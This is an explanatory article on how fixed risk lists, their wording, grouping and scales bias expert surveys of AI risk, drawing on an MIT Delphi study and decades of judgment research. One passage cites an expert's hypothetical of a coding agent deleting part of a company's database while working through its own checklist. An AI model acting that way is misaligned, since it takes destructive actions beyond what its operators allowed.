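# How predefined risk lists shape expert judgments about which AI risks matter

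## What risk lists are and how experts are asked to rank AI risks

A risk list is a fixed set of named risks that a researcher, company or government gives people to score, rank or choose among. Researchers who survey experts on artificial intelligence (AI) usually decide on a list, ask the experts to judge the items on it, and publish the results as a set of priorities. Psychologists and pollsters have shown since the 1970s that how a question is constructed, including which options it lists, can change people's answers. How far this applies to experts judging AI risks is disputed.

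Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave 272 specialists a list of 24 named AI risks in late 2025. The list included "Exposure to toxic content", "Environmental harm" and "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Each specialist could pick up to three, without ranking them, as the ones of most concern over the next five years. The most popular choice, picked by 26.8% of the specialists, covers cyberattacks and weapons. The people who run such a survey make many more decisions than the experts do, some before the experts see the question and some after.

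### From a list to a published priority

The designer of a risk list first has to collect the risks, whether from memory, colleagues or the literature, and decide which sources count. The 24 risks come from a database that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) built from 74 existing frameworks in *The AI Risk Repository*. They left out documents that were not in English or that covered only one industry or one kind of risk, so a hazard that only hospital engineers write about had little chance of getting in.

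That search produced 1,725 entries, too many for anyone to score, so the next step is to group them. A risk list organised into categories and subcategories is called a risk taxonomy. The designer chooses how many groups to have and where to draw the boundaries between them. In this taxonomy, misinformation has two subcategories, while socioeconomic and environmental harm has six. Saeri and colleagues concede that their groups are broad. For example, a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf AI tool fall under the same heading. They accepted this because a finer split would have overburdened the experts.

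The designer then names and defines each group, choosing how broad the wording is and which examples to include. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an American poll from January 2002 in which pollsters asked half the sample whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. For the other half, they replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", and 52% chose that, even though the war on terrorism is only one part of foreign policy.

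The next design choice is presentation, which covers who sees which items, in what order, and whether the list has a residual category, an option such as "other" or "all other causes" for everything not listed. Order matters because people filling in a form tend to choose items near the top, while people surveyed by telephone tend to choose items they hear late. Pollsters at Pew Research Center often shuffle the options for each respondent, which spreads this effect evenly across the options without removing it. Saeri and colleagues showed everybody the whole list for the top-three question. For the detailed scores, each expert rated only the risks in their own field, so 34 people could rate environmental harm and 163 could rate lack of transparency.

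The designer picks a scoring format and often a severity scale. The scale is an ordered set of levels of harm, with examples for each, on which people rate a risk. This survey's scale runs from "negligible" to "catastrophic", where a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of at least $100 billion. The designers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after six experts who tried the survey found it too low. As a result, a loss of $50 billion now falls between "severe" and "catastrophic" and fits neither level.

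The designer must then reduce many answers to one number. The mean and the median can differ widely when a few people give extreme answers, and both hide disagreement. If half a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe at zero and the other half at 20%, the mean is 10%, though nobody gave that answer.

The last step is publication, when researchers choose a cut-off and a headline. Saeri and colleagues report that 18 of the 24 risks reached a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. They call the 10% line a descriptive reference level and add that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. The project's public page, MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives the same count as its first takeaway, then argues that risks of this size require much stronger controls. Burnham's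 *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* presents the top five to business leaders, although the experts were asked about likelihood, severity, vulnerability, responsibility and concern, not urgency.

The ranking can then go into a risk register, the list of risks that an organisation or government keeps and scores to manage them. Slattery and colleagues recommend that companies use the 24 subcategories as a checklist when they review a new product, though a manager who does so may be several steps removed from the people who chose the subcategories.

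### The formats in which experts answer

The broadest division is between closed questions, where people choose or rate options supplied to them, and open questions, where they answer in their own words. After the 2008 American presidential election, pollsters asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their vote, using a closed question for one group and an open question for another. People in the closed group heard five issues and could volunteer another. Pew Research Center reports that 58% of the closed group chose the economy, while 35% of the open group named it. Only 8% of the closed group gave an answer outside the five issues, compared with 43% of the open group.

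Most expert surveys on AI risk use closed questions, which come in several kinds. In a rating question, experts score every risk on the same scale, say from 1 to 5, and can give them all a 4. Other questions ask experts to choose their top few risks. This forces them to prioritize, but it gives no information about the risks they leave out, and the percentage of experts choosing each risk depends on the length of the list. For example, if experts picked three risks at random, each risk would be chosen by about 12.5% of them on a list of 24 and 25% on a list of 12. A share of 20% would therefore be above chance on the longer list and below chance on the shorter one.

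In a full ranking, the expert puts every item in order. Saeri and colleagues decided against this, reasoning that ordering 24 risks is hard work, the lower ranks are noisy, and officials with limited resources need to know the top few anyway. Their trial participants also said that ranking beyond the first few felt artificial.

The most informative format, and the most laborious, is to spread 100 points over the levels of a severity scale. An expert who thinks a risk will probably cause substantial harm but might turn out far worse can put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". The points work as percentages of probability. Numbering the levels 1 to 5 and writing p₁ to p₅ for the points on each, the analyst gets an average severity:

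mean severity = (1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄ + 5·p₅) / 100

For this invented expert the result is (180 + 120 + 50) / 100 = 3.5. The average doesn't show how an expert distributed the points. An expert who puts all 100 points on "substantial" has a mean of 3, and so does one who puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic", even though the first sees no chance of catastrophe and the second sees a 50% chance.

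An organiser can use any of these formats once or repeat it in a Delphi study, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. From the second round on, experts saw charts of how the others had scored each risk, the others' comments and a summary of those comments. Their own earlier answers were already filled in. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. The method lets experts correct a misread definition or learn from each other's reasons. But the list stays the same from round to round, so discussing the scores will not add a risk that the list left out.

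### Four influences, with one example

A list can affect answers through the risks it includes, how finely it divides them, the numbers and examples that come with it, and its wording. Suppose a hospital is about to install an AI system that reads scans and drafts letters to patients. The manager asks the doctors what will cause the first serious complaint about it and offers three options: wrong diagnosis, leak of patient data, or anything else.

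The first issue is what the list includes. The manager did not think of letters that contain invented details, so doctors can report that risk to her only under "anything else", which gets a single number for everything she left out. A doctor who had not thought of the risk either gets no reminder of it.

The second influence is how finely the list divides the possibilities. A partition is a particular way of dividing them into separate options. The list here has three options, and a doctor with no idea of the answer might start by giving each a probability of one third. This starting assumption, that each of n listed options has probability 1/n, is called the ignorance prior. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, illustrate it with a contest among ten candidates about whom a person knows nothing, so each gets 1/10. Now the manager replaces "wrong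 diagnosis" with "missed disease", "false alarm" and "mix-up between two patients". Replacing one option with several more specific ones that together cover the same ground is called unpacking. The list now has five options, three of them about diagnosis, and the ignorance prior gives each option one fifth. For a doctor who starts from that prior, the probability of a complaint about diagnosis has risen from 33% to 60%, though nothing about the hospital or the system has changed.

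Real doctors have relevant knowledge, so they would move away from the equal split. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* claims that people tend to start from the equal split and adjust too little, so their final figures still lean towards it. This is called partition dependence, meaning that a judged probability tends to change when the same possibilities are divided differently. *Support Theory* (1994) offers a related account, in which people judge a possibility more probable when its description spells out its parts, and less probable when the description of its rivals spells out theirs.

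The third influence is the numbers and examples that people see along with the list. Suppose the manager also wants to know how many patients the system will harm in a year. On one version of the form, she mentions that 2,000 patients fell in the hospital last year, and on another, that 20 received the wrong drug. Both figures are true and neither has anything to do with scans, but the doctors who see the larger one may well give larger estimates. This effect is called anchoring: a number or example seen beforehand influences a later estimate. The usual explanation, which goes back to *Judgment under Uncertainty*, is that people start from the number they saw and adjust too little. In a survey on AI risk, the sums of money and death tolls on a severity scale could have the same effect.

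Fourth, a list's wording can affect how experts rank risks. "Leak of patient data" and "strangers reading patients' medical records" can describe the same event, but the second is easier to picture and more alarming. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording or format when the thing asked about stays the same.

The four influences tend to occur together. When the manager split "wrong diagnosis" into three, she also introduced new words, and she may have reminded some doctors of a kind of error they had forgotten. To find out which influence affected the answers, a researcher has to change one thing at a time and compare the results. The standard method is the split-ballot experiment, in which, as NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) explains, randomly chosen groups of respondents get different versions of the same question. Because the groups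 are assigned at random, a clear difference between their answers must come from the question.

### Sensitivity to format and error

Such an experiment shows that answers change with the format, but the researcher would need to know the truth to tell which answers are inaccurate.

Some risk estimates can be checked against records. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people in Oregon to estimate how many Americans die each year from causes such as floods, diabetes and homicide. They first told one group that car accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000, both of which were roughly correct. The group given the larger number made higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which shows that the number people were told affected their answers. Which group came closer to the death statistics varied by cause.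 Lightning killed about 107 people a year, and the group given the larger number was closer, estimating 128 while the other group estimated 64. Botulism killed two people a year, and the group given the smaller number was closer, estimating 88 while the other group estimated 379, but both estimates were far too high.

A record of this kind also lets later researchers overturn a conclusion. Lichtenstein and colleagues famously found that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes, and underestimate less dramatic ones. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, compared later sets of estimates with actual death rates and found that the pattern did not hold.

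Pollsters face the same problem with facts about people's lives. Pew Research Center (2019) asked 4,581 American adults whether they or a close relative had gone through events such as losing a home to foreclosure. Half ticked items on a list, and half answered yes or no to each item. Earlier studies had shown that the two formats can give very different estimates, but it was unclear which was more accurate. The Center concluded that separate yes-or-no questions tend to be more accurate, especially on sensitive subjects. The questions were about events that either had or had not happened, so the answers could be right or wrong.

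Most of the AI risks on these lists can't be checked this way. An expert can start from the history of cybercrime, but there is no past frequency for AI systems that pursue goals of their own or concentrate power in a few hands. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. Waiting until 2030 will be of limited help, because if a catastrophe to which experts gave a 12% chance does not happen, that fits an estimate of 12% and also one of 1%. When experts are asked which three risks concern them most, it is hard to say what outside fact could make an answer wrong.

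If one group of experts uses a coarse list and puts a risk at 10%, and a similar group uses a finer list and puts the same risk at 25%, the list has affected the estimates. At most one of the figures can be right, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer either list.

### Three views of the list

On one view, a list improves expert judgment. It reminds people of risks they would otherwise forget, and gives everyone the same definitions, so that their answers can be compared.

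One view is that a risk list distorts experts' scores. Part of any score comes from how the list's designer divided the possibilities and set the scale, and readers mistake that part for knowledge about the world.

A third view is that the people who write the list set the priorities before any expert answers, because they decide which risks can receive a score.

A person could hold all three views at once, since a list might remind experts of risks and still shift their scores. The disagreement is over how large each effect is, and it depends on questions that evidence can address: whether expertise protects people from these effects, whether changing the list alters the order of the risks or only the size of the scores, whether experts do better with no list, and whether some ways of asking keep the benefits of a list while reducing its influence on the answers.

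## The view that a list improves expert judgment

Defenders of risk lists argue that a shared list with definitions prevents several problems that arise when experts work without one. Experts asked to write down the AI risks that matter most will each write what comes to mind that day. A security engineer may leave out job losses, and an economist may leave out the theft of AI models, though neither thinks the missing risk is small. Two experts may also write "misuse" and mean different things by it. The organiser then cannot tell which differences between the experts' answers are real disagreements.

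### Forgotten risks and loose words

Engineers use checklists to avoid overlooking risks in ordinary projects. *Analyzing and Calibrating Risk Assessment by Software Developers* (2022) gives the usual rationale, that a checklist should help people find more risks than they would unaided and draw attention to those they might neglect. *Risk Checklists*, guidance from the Minnesota Department of Transportation, describes lists of risks that staff identified or encountered on past projects. Staff go through the list as the last step of identifying risks, so that they do not miss common ones. NASA's *Software Risk Management Checklists* instead offers its lists as "starter material" for planning, and warns that some items will not apply to every project. A survey that opens with a list of AI risks also puts the list first, so it cannot show which risks the experts would have thought of on their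 own.

Harris and Sadok (2023), in *How do professionals assess security risks in practice?*, questioned security professionals in Ireland and found no consensus on basic terms, including what counts as a risk. The professionals relied on intuition and past experience and made limited use of their field's formal standards.

AI has the same problem. In the MIT Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues showed experts a definition of each risk before they scored it. The definition for AI pursuing its own goals covers systems that act in conflict with human goals or values, including when people introduce that behaviour during design. Some experts still objected that AI systems have no goals of their own. Another replied that a coding agent has pursued a goal that conflicts with a human one if it deletes part of a company's database while working through a checklist it wrote for itself. The definition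 gave both sides the same text to argue about, though it did not settle the disagreement. Because experts explained their scores in writing, the others could see that a low score might reflect a view about the word "goals".

People who set priorities need to compare risks. Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, which advises organisations to rank risks by their impact, weighted by likelihood. Free-text answers can't be ranked this way until someone groups them. If one expert writes "mass unemployment", another "inequality" and another "economic disruption", someone has to decide whether that is one risk or three. Researchers who use open questions decide this after the answers come in, when the respondents have no say. If they use a list, they decide beforehand, so experts can object to the grouping.

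### Experiments with threat catalogues and checklists

Researchers in security and software engineering have tested lists directly. *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (De Gramatica, Labunets et al., 2015) describes a study of professionals in air traffic management. Those without security expertise assessed security risks using a long list of threats and controls, either written for air traffic management or general. Security experts used the same method without a list. The non-experts identified threats and controls of the same quality as the experts did.

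However, the groups differed in expertise as well as in the materials they used, and no group of non-experts worked without a catalogue. The non-experts might have done nearly as well without one. Participants also found the method easier to use without catalogues, though the statistical evidence was weak. The non-experts mostly worried about navigating the catalogue, especially when it was large and unspecific. The experts valued a catalogue for its common vocabulary and as a check that they had forgotten nothing, two of the benefits that defenders of lists claim.

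Researchers later interviewed 20 experts and concluded that novices mostly use a catalogue to find and communicate information, while experts use it to put their findings in a consistent form and to check for gaps. They then ran experiments with 18 master's students and 15 air traffic management professionals, which partly supported the claim about novices but not the one about experts.

*Less is More* (2022) compared the effect of asking people to look for problems with the effect of also telling them which problems to look for. Its 150 participants, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience, reviewed code changes that contained security flaws. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a flaw. Reviewers who also received a security checklist, even one tailored to the code and its flaws, did no better than those who were only asked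 to focus on security.

Some participants liked the checklist anyway. When they explained how it had helped with one of the flaws, they most often said that it made them check the code again or pointed them to specific places. One had found the flaw before reading the checklist but still said the list helped, because it prompted another look.

This result weakens the case for lists in expert surveys. An expert who opens a survey on AI risk already knows to think about AI risks, so she may have had most of the benefit before she reads the first item. But a list may help her memory more than it helped the code reviewers, who could reread the code on the screen, because she has nothing to reread when she thinks about the next five years.

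### Risks noticed and decisions changed

*The influence of checklists and roles on software practitioner risk perception* (Keil, Li and colleagues, 2008) examined both the risks practitioners perceive and the decisions they make. *The Impact of Risk Checklists on Project Manager's Risk Perception* (Li, 2013) reports that, in earlier research, managers with a checklist identified more risks, but the number they identified had no significant correlation with their decisions. Li suggests that this is because some risks matter much more than others. A manager who knows that the only customer is about to pull out will probably stop the project, however many other risks a checklist brings to mind.

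A related experiment did find an effect on decisions. Du, Keil and colleagues (2006), in *The Role of Perceived Control, Attention-Shaping, and Expertise*, asked 102 experienced practitioners and 105 students to play a role in an IT project and assess its risks. They tested the effect of an "attention-shaping tool", which directs people to particular risks as a checklist does. The later journal version, *Attention-shaping tools, expertise, and perceived control in IT project risk assessment* (2007), covers 118 experts and 140 novices. The tool affected how much risk people perceived and whether they would continue the project. Experts perceived more risk than novices, but expertise generally did not affect the decision.

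These experiments all found that a list changes what people notice, but their results differ on whether it changes what people do. The effect on noticing matters more for a survey of AI experts, because the experts give judgments and someone else makes the decisions.

### Lists for people who build AI systems

Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, note that AI risk taxonomies range from "top ten" lists to collections of more than a thousand entries. They think the taxonomies define risks well enough but give developers little help in working out which ones apply. An AI model's tendency to invent facts may be a serious problem when it summarises legal contracts but not when it suggests ideas for a short story.

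Piorkowski and colleagues at IBM expect that no one in an organisation will know every risk, so they want a tool that teaches users about risks while helping to identify them. They illustrate their design with a worked example, which does not show whether developers using the tool foresee more harms. They also mention Wang and colleagues' system, which helps people spot risks while they are still trying out prompts, the instructions they type into a model. Tools of this kind best fit the claim that defenders make about lists, because they may introduce users to risks they did not know about.

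*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) is written for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level abilities. It argues that checklists may also raise awareness of risk across the company and help create a "safety culture", in which employees try to minimise risks in their everyday work. But it advises companies to add more open-ended prompts that encourage creative thinking.

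### The Carnegie Mellon method for ranking risks

A list that helps people notice risks may still be a poor basis for ranking them. Around 2000, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a method for building a list that people can rank. In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking* (2000), Morgan, Florig and colleagues note that an agency may be responsible for thousands of hazards, which is more than anyone can compare. The paper does not give these figures, but a list of 24 risks contains 276 possible pairs, and the 1,725 entries that Slattery and colleagues collected contain nearly 1.5 million. Someone therefore has to group the hazards first, and the grouping affects the result, because a hazard that ranks low by itself may rank high as part of a broad category.

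Morgan and colleagues argue that a good set of categories should be logically consistent, so that each hazard falls into exactly one category. It should also match how agencies divide their responsibilities, because otherwise nobody will act on the ranking. They add that it should be fair to the people who bear the different risks and suit the limits and biases of human thinking. These aims can conflict. A category that matches one department's duties may combine hazards that have little in common, and a perfectly logical scheme may have too many categories for anyone to keep in mind.

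Florig and colleagues turned this into a full procedure in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* (2001):

1. The organisers define the risks and group them into categories.
2. They choose the attributes on which to compare the risks, such as expected deaths, injuries and how well scientists understand the risk.
3. They write a summary sheet for each risk, which describes it by the same attributes in the same format.
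4. The participants rank the risks, alone and in groups.
5. The organisers report the ranking, along with the issues that came up in the discussions.

In the fourth step, each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks. Each also assigns a weight to every attribute, and the organisers calculate the ranking that those weights imply. Someone who gave deaths the most weight but ranked a rarely fatal risk first can then reconsider the weights or the ranking. The group then discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking, though members can still record a different ranking of their own.

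The researchers tested the method on the dangers to pupils at an imaginary middle school. About two hundred risk managers took part, and the rankings they gave directly agreed reasonably well with those calculated from their weights. This suggests that they applied their values consistently, but it does not show that their rankings were correct. The school was also an easy case in one respect, because the organisers could use accident and illness rates for children, and most AI risks have no such record.

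### Why the MIT researchers used a fixed list

Saeri and colleagues faced the same problem of numbers and dealt with it more simply, by adopting an existing 24-part taxonomy. Their first reason was that, when they designed the study, they judged it to be the most comprehensive synthesis of AI risks available. They also considered the categories in the AI risk framework of NIST, the American standards institute, and the risk tiers in the European Union's AI Act, but found these narrower, tied to particular regulations, or at a level of detail that did not suit a survey.

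Saeri and colleagues say the taxonomy was also designed so that its categories would be distinct from one another and together cover the whole field. If two items overlap, experts may count the same harm twice, and if the list has gaps, a high rank means only that a risk ranked above the others on the list. But they also acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could plausibly belong under both "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Slattery and colleagues had filed each risk in their database under the single most relevant heading, but this does not stop the risks themselves from overlapping.

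The experts' comments show that they scored underlying causes in different ways. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophic harm, reasoning that it directly causes other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its consequences were "better captured by follow-on risks" elsewhere on the list. Both approaches are sensible, but experts who take the first will rate underlying causes much higher than those who take the second, even if they agree about what will happen. The shared definitions did not specify which approach to take, so the list did not make these scores comparable.

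The remaining reason is the experts' time. The task was heavy, by a rough count that is not in the paper. Scoring one risk's severity in two scenarios took 10 entries. Rating the vulnerability of 7 kinds of organisation or person and of 14 industries, and the responsibility of the same 7 kinds, took another 28. An expert who knew about ten of the risks would have faced 380 entries. Splitting each of those risks in two would have raised the total to 760, before any written explanations. The researchers could have used a finer list by asking less about each risk, but they preferred the detail.

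### What defenders concede

A list helps people only with the risks it includes. In the 2007 experiment on IT projects, the tool helped novices identify the risks it covered but gave them blind spots for others. Experiments with fault trees (diagrams of the ways a machine can fail) have found that people can also fail to notice that a list is incomplete. Choosing the broadest list available, as the MIT researchers did, makes an omission less likely but does not help experts spot one.

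Finding more risks also doesn't necessarily mean judging them better. In *Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism*, Jørgensen ran four experiments with software developers in Ukraine, Vietnam and Poland and project managers in Norway. Jørgensen randomly assigned participants to spend either a little time or much more time identifying risks. Immediately afterwards, the developers estimated how much work a software project would take, and the managers estimated a project's chance of success. All four experiments supported the hypothesis that identifying more risks can make people more optimistic and more confident.

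Jørgensen offers several explanations. People probably name the worst risks first, so the last ones they think of are minor and are freshest in mind when they make the estimate. They may also take the difficulty of finding another risk as a sign that few remain, or feel that they can control a risk once they have identified it. Jørgensen chose simple projects so that extra effort was unlikely to uncover important risks, and still recommends identifying risks thoroughly. The participants had to think of the risks themselves, but someone reading a finished list doesn't, so the explanation about difficulty may not apply to surveys. The one about control might.

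These experiments measured the number or quality of the risks that people found, or what people decided and estimated afterwards. Researchers could test directly whether a list improves a ranking by using the causes of death that Lichtenstein and colleagues studied. One group would rank the causes from a list with definitions, another would write down and rank the largest causes without a list, and the researchers would compare both rankings with death statistics.

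## The view that a list distorts the numbers experts give

A list that reminds experts of a risk they had forgotten can also change the numbers they give to all the other risks. Psychologists and decision researchers have found several ways this happens, mostly in studies about cars, causes of death, the weather and hotel prices, where they could change one feature of the list and leave the rest alone.

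### Options left off the list

In the best-known experiment, from 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave college students a fault tree of the reasons why a car fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the design. One group of 93 students saw six causes and a residual category, "All Other Problems". They imagined 100 delayed trips and divided them among the seven options. Two smaller groups did the same with a diagram that left out three of the six causes. The researchers told all the students that the categories probably did not cover every possibility.

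When a diagram of the causes of car failure leaves one out, that cause's share of failures should move to "other problems". Students who saw the full diagram attributed 39% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and mischief combined, and 7.8% to other problems. The 29 students whose diagram left out those three causes should therefore have attributed 46.8% to other problems, but they attributed only 14%.

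| Cause | Full diagram | Shortened diagram | Full-diagram answers, rescaled to four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 12.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, mischief | 39.0% | not shown | not shown |

Slovic and colleagues do not calculate the rescaled figures, which come from dropping the three missing causes from the full-diagram answers and scaling up the other four to total 100%. These figures are within about one percentage point of what the students wrote. On average, the students answered as though a car could not fail to start because of its starter or its ignition.

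The other shortened diagram left out the battery, the fuel system and the engine. The share given to "other problems" should have risen to 61.1%, but the students gave it 22.7%. They moved about 28% of the missing share into that category, compared with about 16% for the first shortened diagram.

The researchers repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The 16 mechanics who saw a shortened diagram assigned 21.5% to "other problems", while the answers of 13 colleagues who saw the full diagram implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. That is a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the omitted problems' share to "other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same shortened diagram. However, groups of 13 and 16 mechanics are too small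 to conclude much from the difference.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave a lower overall chance that a car would fail to start. If this carries over to AI, a list that leaves out a major risk could inflate the shares experts give to the risks it names and make AI as a whole look safer.

### Forgetting, ambiguity and trust

Slovic and colleagues explain these results by availability, the tendency to judge something likely when examples of it come easily to mind. A diagram that shows the battery but omits the ignition reminds people of flat batteries but not of faulty spark plugs.

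Hirt and Castellan gave a different explanation in 1988. They argued that the labels on a fault tree are ambiguous, so someone who finds no branch for ignition may count a bad spark plug under "engine". That person remembered the problem but put it in a category the researchers did not expect. On this account, the listed causes get higher estimates because people interpret them more broadly when fewer are listed.

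People may also trust the diagram. A student who assumes that a competent designer would list the main causes can reasonably infer that the unlisted ones are rare and give "other" a small number, even though the diagram is misleading.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied how credible the cover story was, asked people to generate causes of a fault, and separately asked people to sort causes into categories. Participants had clear ideas about what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimation to credibility. They concluded that availability is a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity adds to the threat whenever designers can't make the categories clear.

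Their finding on trust may not hold for every list. Experts who know that a risk taxonomy draws on 74 earlier frameworks have better reason to trust it than students have to trust a drawing of a car's faults. AI risk lists do contain ambiguity, because headings such as "weapons & cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities" can overlap. If Saeri and colleagues had left out "dangerous capabilities", many experts would probably have scored AI help with biological weapons under "weapons & cyberattacks" instead.

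Omission inflates the listed options only when the answers have a fixed total. The students had to account for exactly 100 trips, so any trips they did not assign to the ignition went to other causes. Similarly, when experts choose their top three risks and the organisers leave out a popular one, the experts who would have chosen it will probably choose another risk instead. When experts score each risk separately, there is no fixed total, so an omitted risk gets no score and the other scores need not change.

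The effect should be strongest when the missing item is large and few respondents would have thought of it themselves. In the experiments in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased by omissions but still did not fully adjust for them.

### Support theory

The 1978 researchers split branches as well as removing them. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of the original paper, reports that people gave a branch more importance when it was shown as two separate branches. Adding detail to the diagram without creating new branches had only small effects. For a list of AI risks, this would mean that an extra entry matters more than a longer definition.

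Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994, offers an explanation. It starts from the idea that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description has a level of support, written s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that description A is true rather than its rival B is:

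P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory then assumes that unpacking a description can raise its support. If A covers the same ground as A₁ and A₂ together, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts may remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, and it makes the ones they already knew more prominent. In the hospital example, suppose that for one doctor "wrong diagnosis" has a support of 30 and everything else has 60. The doctor puts the chance that the first serious complaint about the AI system concerns diagnosis at 30/90, or 33%. If the form instead lists "a missed disease, a false alarm or a mix-up between patients", and these have supports of 20, 15 and 10, the doctor's estimate rises to 45/105, or 43%. The supports are invented, but the increase follows from the formula.

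It also explains why separately judged parts can add up to more than the whole. When the manager asks only about missed diseases, the doctor compares a specific, vivid possibility with a vague "anything else". When she asks only about false alarms, missed diseases become part of that vague remainder. Each part is judged higher because it is spelled out while the alternatives are not.

Tversky and Koehler found this pattern with causes of death. On average, people put the chance that a death in the United States was due to natural causes at 58%. Their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes averaged 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The death rates in the chapter by Slovic and colleagues imply that the right answer was about 92%, counting every death from disease as natural, so asking about the causes separately produced the more accurate total. Support theory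 predicts that the description changes the answer, but it doesn't imply that the shorter description is unbiased.

With only two possibilities, there is no vague remainder, and the formula makes the two answers add up to 100%. Ding and Feldman checked this by asking 603 Americans for the chance that something would happen and the chance that it would not, using five questions in two wordings each. In nine of the ten cases, they found no evidence that the average answers failed to add up to 100%. The exception was a question about whether one share would rise more than 29 others, where the two averages added up to about 94%.

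Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory in 1997, so that parts named together in one description can have less support than the same parts judged separately. Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking can even lower a judged probability if the examples are untypical. For example, "harm from AI, such as a misprinted invoice or any other harm" may seem less likely than plain "harm from AI", because the invoice draws people's attention to an untypical harm. Unpacking should therefore raise estimates most when a broad heading covers likely or vivid parts that people wouldn't have thought of, and have little effect when the parts are obvious from the heading.

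In the MIT survey, 18 risks reached a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If each had exactly that chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. This calculation is not in the paper, and the risks are not independent. One event could count under several headings, which would make the combined figure lower. But an expert who accepts the 18 separate figures and finds a combined figure near 85% absurd has to explain how the risks overlap or revise some of the figures.

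### The pull of equal shares

Support theory does not need the number of options to matter in itself. Partition dependence does. A simple formula mixes the ignorance prior of 1/n with what the person believes:

p = w(1/n) + (1 − w)s

Here p is the probability the person states, and s is the probability the person would state if the list had no influence. This s differs from the s of support theory. The weight w runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the answer moves toward equal shares. At w = 0 the list makes no difference, and at w = 1 the person divides 100% by the number of options. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) uses a model of this kind, combining the support for an event with a prior belief that all events are equally likely.

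Suppose an expert believes that a certain outcome has a 2% chance, and suppose w is 0.4. The figures are invented to show how the formula works:

| Options on the list | Equal share | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.4 × 33.3% + 0.6 × 2% = 14.5% |
| 5 | 20% | 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2% |

The expert's belief is 2% in every row, and the stated figure would match it only on a list of 50 options, where an equal share is also 2%. For outcomes the expert thinks likely, the stated figure is too low instead. A belief of 60% becomes 44% on a list of five.

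The row with five options is relevant to the MIT survey, whose severity scale has five levels. Equal shares would put 20 of the 100 points on "catastrophic". If w were 0.4, an expert who believed the probability was only about 3.3% would state 10%, the survey's reference level. If w were 0.1, a stated 10% would reflect a belief of about 9%, so the distortion would be small. The value of w among those experts is unknown.

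In 2003, Fox and Rottenstreich tried to isolate people's tendency to give each possibility an equal share of the probability. They varied the wording of a question so that people would mentally divide the same possibilities differently, because lists of different lengths could also have reminded people of different things. One group judged the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, yes and no. Another judged the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Everyone knows the days of the week, so forgetting can't explain a difference between the groups.

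People gave higher probabilities when the wording suggested two possibilities. Across three questions of this type, 49% of people answered with the equal share when the wording suggested many possibilities, compared with 19% when it suggested two. But the experiments were small, with 42 to 144 participants each.

Ding and Feldman repeated four of the five studies with 603 participants. They preregistered the work, fixing and publishing their plans before collecting the data. Five of the questions asked for a probability. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the wording that suggests two possibilities and the second is for the wording that suggests many.

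| Question | Equal shares | Average answers | Implied w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Sunday be the hottest day of the week? | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% | 0.15 |
| Will Michigan win the scoring title among seven lacrosse teams? | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.08 |
| Will IBM's share price rise most among 30 companies? | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% | 0.04 |
| Will the warmest day fall on a weekday? | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% | 0.47 |
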